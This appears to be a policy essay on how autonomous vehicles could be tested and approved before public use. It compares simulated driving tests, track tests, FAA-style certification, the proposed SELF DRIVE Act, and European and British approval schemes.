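The competency test also measures excessive caution, which is relevant to Cummings's worry about phantom braking. Autoware overreacted to about 80% of the cars that cut in front of it. Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause a rear-end crash.

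The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The software drives through simulated traffic in which other vehicles make dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do. The testers correct for this by giving each crash less weight. If the simulation makes a move 1,000 times as common as it really is, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps, the testers estimated that Autoware would crash 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

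In principle, a regulator could use this method to check the 10% bar before a car carries anyone. But the simulation would have to be accurate to well within 10%. Its human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, but this is partly because the team had adjusted their errors to match real crash patterns. Liu and colleagues also skipped Autoware's perception software and gave the system the location of every object. The simulation therefore tested its decisions but not its vision, where Cummings expects the worst failures. They acknowledge that the gap between simulation and reality is one of the biggest challenges for the method.

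Liu and colleagues also tested vision on a real track, using a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software. The car passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. These results do not contradict Cummings's trials. The Tesla was going 20 miles per hour, and braking from 40 takes about four times the distance. Passing five out of five runs also supports only 55% reliability at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues present the track tests as showing that the method works on a real car, not as an overall assessment of Tesla.

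### Strict at first, easier later

Cummings told Martin that vision tests should be much stricter in the early days of driverless cars, because people had died and the sensors had serious limitations. She would accept easier tests as engineers fixed those problems. She compared this to graduated licensing, under which new drivers earn full privileges in stages, and said teenagers should face far more testing than she did at 50.

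Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan had considered the same comparison in 2015 and found that it only partly works. According to the summary of their reasoning in Schmitz's *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?*, a new driver who practices in the rain becomes a better driver generally, but a self-driving car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't, and experience in other situations won't help. That is less true now that companies use data from their fleets to train the next version, but each version is new software, and someone has to decide whether to test it again.

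Sivak and Schoettle saw a use for limited licenses. A car that could not handle snow or darkness could get a license for clear weather or daytime only, and the company could apply for a wider one after improving the car (Crowe, 2015, *Should Self-Driving Cars Have to Pass Road Tests?*). The IDA, a research institute that advises the US military, has proposed a similar license for autonomous systems in general that would cover only the conditions in which testing has shown the system to be dependable.

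A regulator could keep the standard where it is and let each company earn permission to drive on more roads and in more kinds of weather. This seems better than making the test easier over time. Waymo's good record is a reason to trust Waymo, but it is weak evidence about the safety of a company that launches its first robotaxi next year. And as fleets grow, the same failure rate injures more people.

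Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists do. That may well be true of the public, but an exam could also reassure people more than it should, since an ordinary driving test would have missed Autoware's left-turn problem almost every time.

### Should every software update mean a new test?

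A human driver keeps the same brain after the test, but a company can change its cars' software overnight. In 2018, Cummings asked whether self-driving cars should be tested again with each new model or each upgrade, and said that nobody had the answer.

Crowe reports that Sivak and Schoettle wanted to test each new model rather than each individual car. That makes sense for hardware, but two cars of the same model may drive very differently if their software differs. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is impractical or impossible for systems whose behavior changes over time, and recommends gathering evidence throughout a system's life.

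Full retesting could also make cars less safe for a while. If a company had to spend 48 days on the track before releasing a fix for cars that drive past stopped school buses, either the faulty version would stay on the road or the whole fleet would have to park. But without any retesting, the original test result would soon mean very little. A workable compromise might be to rerun the simulated tests for every update and repeat the track tests only for major changes. California already makes a similar distinction for material changes, but someone still has to decide which changes are material.

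### Training for the test

Companies could also train their software on the specific images, dummy and track used in a test, if they know them in advance. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well the car performs on ordinary streets. AAA's rising scores could reflect better detection in general, better performance on dummies, or both.

Examiners can make it harder for companies to tune their cars to the test by keeping the images secret and varying the runs. Liu and colleagues randomize the traffic on each lap for this reason. But federal law requires that others be able to repeat a standard's tests. NHTSA could perhaps publish the rules for generating test cases and keep the specific cases secret until the day of the test.

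The need for a surprise test gives Cummings a stronger argument for an outside examiner than the lack of a definition of "safe enough" does. A company can run a published test on its own car, but someone else has to set a test that the company hasn't seen.

### Rare hazards and AV STEP

Even a well-designed test will miss some dangers. A developer of automated shuttles wrote in World Economic Forum (2018) that no test track is like the country's roads, and asked how a car would respond to a vehicle driving the wrong way. He proposed staged trials like those for new medicines. Liu concedes that no test can prevent every crash, but says a driver's test would still keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, as it does poor human drivers.

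The evidence on ordinary driving favors Liu. He and his colleagues cite research that found that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. A test of basic skills would cover the kind of driving in which most crashes occur, though it would not catch every fault.

In its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary program for overseeing vehicles with automated driving systems, NHTSA said that existing methods could not conclusively determine whether such a system is safe. Responding to that statement on a podcast, Cummings agreed that NHTSA's current methods were inadequate but blamed the agency. She said it had known since about 2010 that self-driving cars were coming and could have spent those 15 years developing better methods. She expects the solution to combine testing with statistical models, which is roughly what Liu has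 built.

In her reply, she explains why the methods are missing but does not provide them. A better reply is that "conclusively" sets the bar too high, since states require the human driving test even though it does not conclusively show that a teenager is safe.

She is also a little unfair about the research. The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, paid for part of Liu's work, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). That earlier version of the work called its first part the "Driver Licensing Test". NHTSA (2026) has presented its own track tests, in which driver-assistance cars faced sudden braking, cut-ins and obstacles that came into view late. Virginia Tech (2025) is working with AstaZero, a Swedish test facility, on a repeatable process for testing automated vehicles. But most of this work is recent, and none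 of it has yet become a test that a robotaxi must pass.

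## Would aircraft-style approval work for cars?

Even if NHTSA adopted one of these tests as a federal standard, the manufacturer would still declare that its own car had passed. In aviation, the FAA decides whether an aircraft passes. According to Duke Today, Cummings told congressional staff in 2018 that NHTSA gets involved with new technology later than the FAA or the Food and Drug Administration, although all three oversee similarly innovative industries.

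### The cockpit accidents of the 1980s and 1990s

Cummings told Physics Today that "a lot of people had to die" before aviation learned how pilots and computers should work together. A chart published with the interview shows yearly accidents worldwide among aircraft certified to carry at least six people. The number has generally fallen since the 1970s, with short rises in the 1980s and 1990s. The chart doesn't adjust for the number of flights, so growth in air travel may explain part of those rises.

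These accidents are weak evidence for approval before service, because the airliners of that period had already been certified and her own F/A-18 was a military jet outside the FAA's process. Certification did not end the problem. In 2010, she recalled, an engine failed on an Airbus flying from Singapore to Sydney, and uncoordinated alarms bombarded the pilots. Aviation learned many of its lessons by investigating accidents and then changing designs, training and procedures.

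The accidents do support the narrower claim that an examiner should study both the machine and the people who work with it. This applies most directly to driver assistance, where the driver and the car share the driving, and to the remote operators who help robotaxis.

### How the FAA approves a design

Type certification starts early, while engineers are still designing the aircraft:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate.
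2. The FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, the list of safety rules that the design must meet. If a new feature falls outside the existing rules, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
3. They agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
4. The manufacturer carries out the work, and the FAA reviews the results and takes part in flight tests.
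5. The FAA issues the type certificate. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.
6. If the manufacturer later makes a major change to the design, it has to get that approved too.

The process usually takes three to five years, according to NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). During that time the manufacturer must identify the functions that safety depends on, work out how they could fail, rate each failure by severity and likelihood, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

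Unlike the examiner in Cummings's driving test, the FAA looks at design as well as performance. The two methods would catch different faults. A track test might show that a car misses pedestrians at night. A design review might have shown that Cruise's software could reject correct laser data about a bus, a fault that might never appear on a track. NHTSA noted in 2016 that this kind of safety work would be difficult to evaluate by looking at a finished vehicle.

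Special conditions also weaken the objection that nobody can approve a technology without an existing standard. The FAA writes requirements for a single design when it has to, though it needs engineers who understand the new feature well enough to write them.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates some of the checking to experts employed by the manufacturer, as federal law has allowed since 1958. They examine designs on the FAA's behalf, while the agency supervises them and makes the final decision. NHTSA described delegation as one way the FAA keeps most certifications to three to five years, and called the practice "somewhat similar to self-certification".

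The Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly aircraft-style approval can fail. The FAA certified the plane in 2017 as a change to an existing design. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for delegating certification work to manufacturers.

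Approval before service failed in large part because the FAA relied on Boeing's account of its own design. That reliance is the part of the process most like the American system for cars, so the case supports Cummings's distrust of companies that judge themselves. A defender of self-certification could still cite the case, because it also shows that a government certificate does not guarantee an independent check. If Congress copied the FAA's system for cars, company staff would probably do most of the approval work, because the companies employ most of the experts.

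### Could the process keep up with cars?

The FAA warned NHTSA in 2016 that the two industries are different. The FAA deals with a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, while NHTSA oversees many carmakers that release new models every year. This is a serious objection to approving every car the way the FAA approves aircraft, but it is less serious for automated driving systems, since only a handful of companies run driverless cars in the United States.

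In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency already has to certify that new cars meet emissions limits before they can be sold, though it relies heavily on the manufacturers' own tests. Releasing new models every year evidently does not rule out approval before sale.

Software updates are a harder problem, as they are for a driving test. The FAA examines major changes more closely than minor ones, but it is hard to tell whether a change to a neural network is major or minor, because retraining the network to correct one error can alter its responses to other inputs.

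Roads are also less controlled than airspace. Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, and the pilots around them are trained. A robotaxi shares the street with children, cyclists and drunk drivers, so a list of foreseeable hazards would cover less of what it meets. But a car can usually stop when something goes wrong, and an airliner in flight can't.

The FAA exempts some aircraft from the full process. In June 2016 it issued a rule that lets people fly small drones within sight without airworthiness certification. NHTSA linked the lighter treatment to the much larger number of drone makers and designs. A robotaxi can do far more damage than a small drone, but the rule shows that even the FAA adapts approval to the product.

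### NHTSA's 2016 options and the cost of waiting

NHTSA's 2016 policy discussed pre-market approval without endorsing it. The agency buys some cars from dealers after they go on sale and tests them, concentrating on the standards and models that pose the greatest risk. It said this had worked well and that serious violations were rare. But those were violations of equipment standards, so their rarity is little evidence of how well software drives.

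Full approval would require Congress to pass a law banning the sale of an automated car until NHTSA had assessed and approved it. Where no standard covered the car's behavior, the agency would at first have to rely on engineering judgment, which would make its decisions hard for companies to predict.

The policy also gave figures for the Boeing 787, whose certification took eight years and about 200,000 hours of FAA staff time. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is 100 person-years of work, or 12 to 13 people working full time for eight years. That is a small team for such a complicated aircraft, although the total leaves out the work of Boeing's own experts. NHTSA would still struggle to match it, because its automation office was once down to four people, who would need 25 years to do the same amount of work.

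The eight years also included development, which overlaps with certification from the concept stage. American Action Forum's *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety* (2016), which opposed pre-market approval, put the time to bring an airliner to market at about eight years, including one year for flight testing and certification, compared with three to four years for a car.

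Hagemann (2016) argued in *Public Interest Comment*, written for the libertarian Niskanen Center, that delaying driverless cars would lead to more deaths. He quoted an estimate by the researchers Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney that more than 250,000 people would die on American roads during an eight-year approval process. That is roughly eight times the 35,092 road deaths in 2015. Using this figure to measure the harm from delay assumes that driverless cars would otherwise have ended all road deaths immediately.

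The actual rollout was much slower. By June 2026, nearly ten years later, Waymo's cars had covered only a distance over which human driving would lead to about three deaths on average. Keeping Waymo off the road until then would have meant many more injuries, if its figures are right, but few additional deaths.

The argument that approval would cause deaths by delaying driverless cars is stronger over the long term. Suppose driverless cars will eventually prevent 10,000 deaths a year. If approval pushes the whole rollout back by one year, about 10,000 more people will die, most of them long after the approval is over. The number of extra deaths therefore depends on whether approval delays the whole rollout. A bad crash can also cause delay, as the end of Uber's and Cruise's programs shows.

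Scholars have continued to disagree. *Steering Towards Safety* (2023) contrasts Thierer and Watney, who think the opportunities lost to stricter rules outweigh the benefits, with Spencer Mathews, a legal scholar who wants regulators involved at every stage of design.

American Action Forum also argued that recalls, lawsuits and insurance already give companies enough reason to be careful. Lawsuits probably influence a company like Waymo, whose parent has a lot to lose, but they are a weaker deterrent for a startup that could go bankrupt after one serious crash. The group also warned about delays, saying that medical devices reach patients four years later in the United States than in Europe. But Europe also requires outside bodies to assess higher-risk devices before sale, so this is stronger evidence against slow approval than against approval itself.

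Hagemann also worried that small companies might not be able to afford the lawyers for an approval process, as Google could. He cited Comma.ai, a startup that canceled a device for adding automated features to cars after NHTSA demanded information about it. His concern seems right, and a regulator could reduce the problem by charging small companies less or by limiting their first approval to a few streets.

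NHTSA described a hybrid that would be much less work than full approval. Companies would keep certifying whatever federal standards cover. NHTSA, or an outside expert it hired and supervised, would approve features that no standard covers, which today would include most driving behavior. Companies could self-certify those features once NHTSA had written standards for them.

The agency compared this hybrid to the rules for hazardous cargo, under which the Department of Transportation allows self-certification in many cases but requires an independent body's approval for some of the riskiest activities. Hagemann preferred the hybrid to full approval but rejected the comparison, because hazardous cargo endangers people and self-driving cars should save lives overall. That argument assumes a particular company's cars are safe, which is what an examiner would be checking. Congress did not create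 the hybrid, and NHTSA's later guidance included no approval process.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

The industry now wants national rules. In a 2025 survey cited by Ahsan and colleagues, more than 93% of its chief executives called a federal framework the most important step toward safe deployment. The bill it prefers is the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390. A trade group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill despite union opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

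The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would bar a company from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the bill, the safety case would have to describe the system's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, and the company's hazard analysis and cybersecurity plan. It would also have to explain how the car detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obeys traffic law, and reaches a safe stop when it cannot continue.

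Under the bill, a manufacturer could sell a car without anyone outside the company having read its safety case. The manufacturer would certify that it had completed the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request. It would also choose the criteria for judging its own results. NHTSA could regulate what a safety case contains and write standards defining the required skills, but the manufacturer would not need the agency's approval to sell the car.

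This is still more than federal law requires now. A company would have to explain in writing why it believes each version of its software is safe, and investigators could later compare its reasons with what happened on the road. The bill would also make companies report their mileage every quarter for about five years, along with crashes that meet the bill's definition. That would fill an important gap, because Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage.

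In return, states could not ban the sale of a system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. The bill preserves some state authority, so its effect on California's permits is hard to predict. If courts read the restriction broadly, a document written by the company could replace the most demanding outside review in the country, which would be a step backward from Cummings's point of view.

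Congress has also considered a stricter standard for driverless trucks. In May 2026, a House committee voted 62–2 for a transportation bill that includes one, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, which is more definite than the SELF DRIVE Act's test of no "unreasonable risk". Remote drivers would need to be licensed and located in the United States. An advisory committee would consider how many trucks one person should oversee, a question close to Cummings's research on remote operators.

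The SELF DRIVE Act has had less support. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Peters and colleagues reported that the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on it in mid-June, though committee leaders hoped to add it to the larger transportation bill. Versions introduced in 2017 and 2021 never became law, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

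### Approval in Europe, Britain and the UN rules

Under the European Union's type approval system, a national authority appoints a technical service, often a private testing company, to run tests and audit the manufacturer's safety work. The examiners do not work for the manufacturer, although the manufacturer usually pays for the tests. EU rules adopted in 2022 also limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year, so that a mistake would affect only a small fleet.

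Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorization for self-driving, which the government grants only if it decides that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The law aims for these vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver because it excludes drunk and distracted ones. A named company remains responsible for how the car drives after authorization. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with smaller passenger services before that.

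The United Nations forum on vehicle rules aimed to adopt a global regulation on automated driving in June 2026. Its negotiators planned two parallel versions, because some countries approve cars and others let manufacturers certify them. The United States could therefore adopt the technical requirements and keep self-certification.

| System | Who judges safety before public use? | Would it meet Cummings's demand? |
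|---|---|---|
| Current US federal system | The manufacturer | No |
| SELF DRIVE Act | The manufacturer, through its safety case | No |
| NHTSA's 2016 hybrid | NHTSA or an expert it supervises, for features without a standard | Yes, until self-certification takes over |
| FAA type certification | The FAA, with much of the work delegated to company staff | Partly |
| EU type approval | A public authority and the technical service it appoints | Yes |
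| British authorization | The government | Yes, once the full scheme starts |
| UN regulation | An authority or the manufacturer, depending on the country | Only in countries that require approval |

Even independent examiners can miss a fault when a company knows the test in advance. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions approval in Europe and the United States because their software recognized the laboratory test and reduced pollution only during it. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

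In 2016, NHTSA mentioned cheating on emissions tests when it argued for varying its own tests. It believed that it already had the power to vary them, but suggested that Congress confirm it. The law requires "objective" standards, which might seem to rule out varied tests because a 1970s interpretation required identical results under identical conditions.
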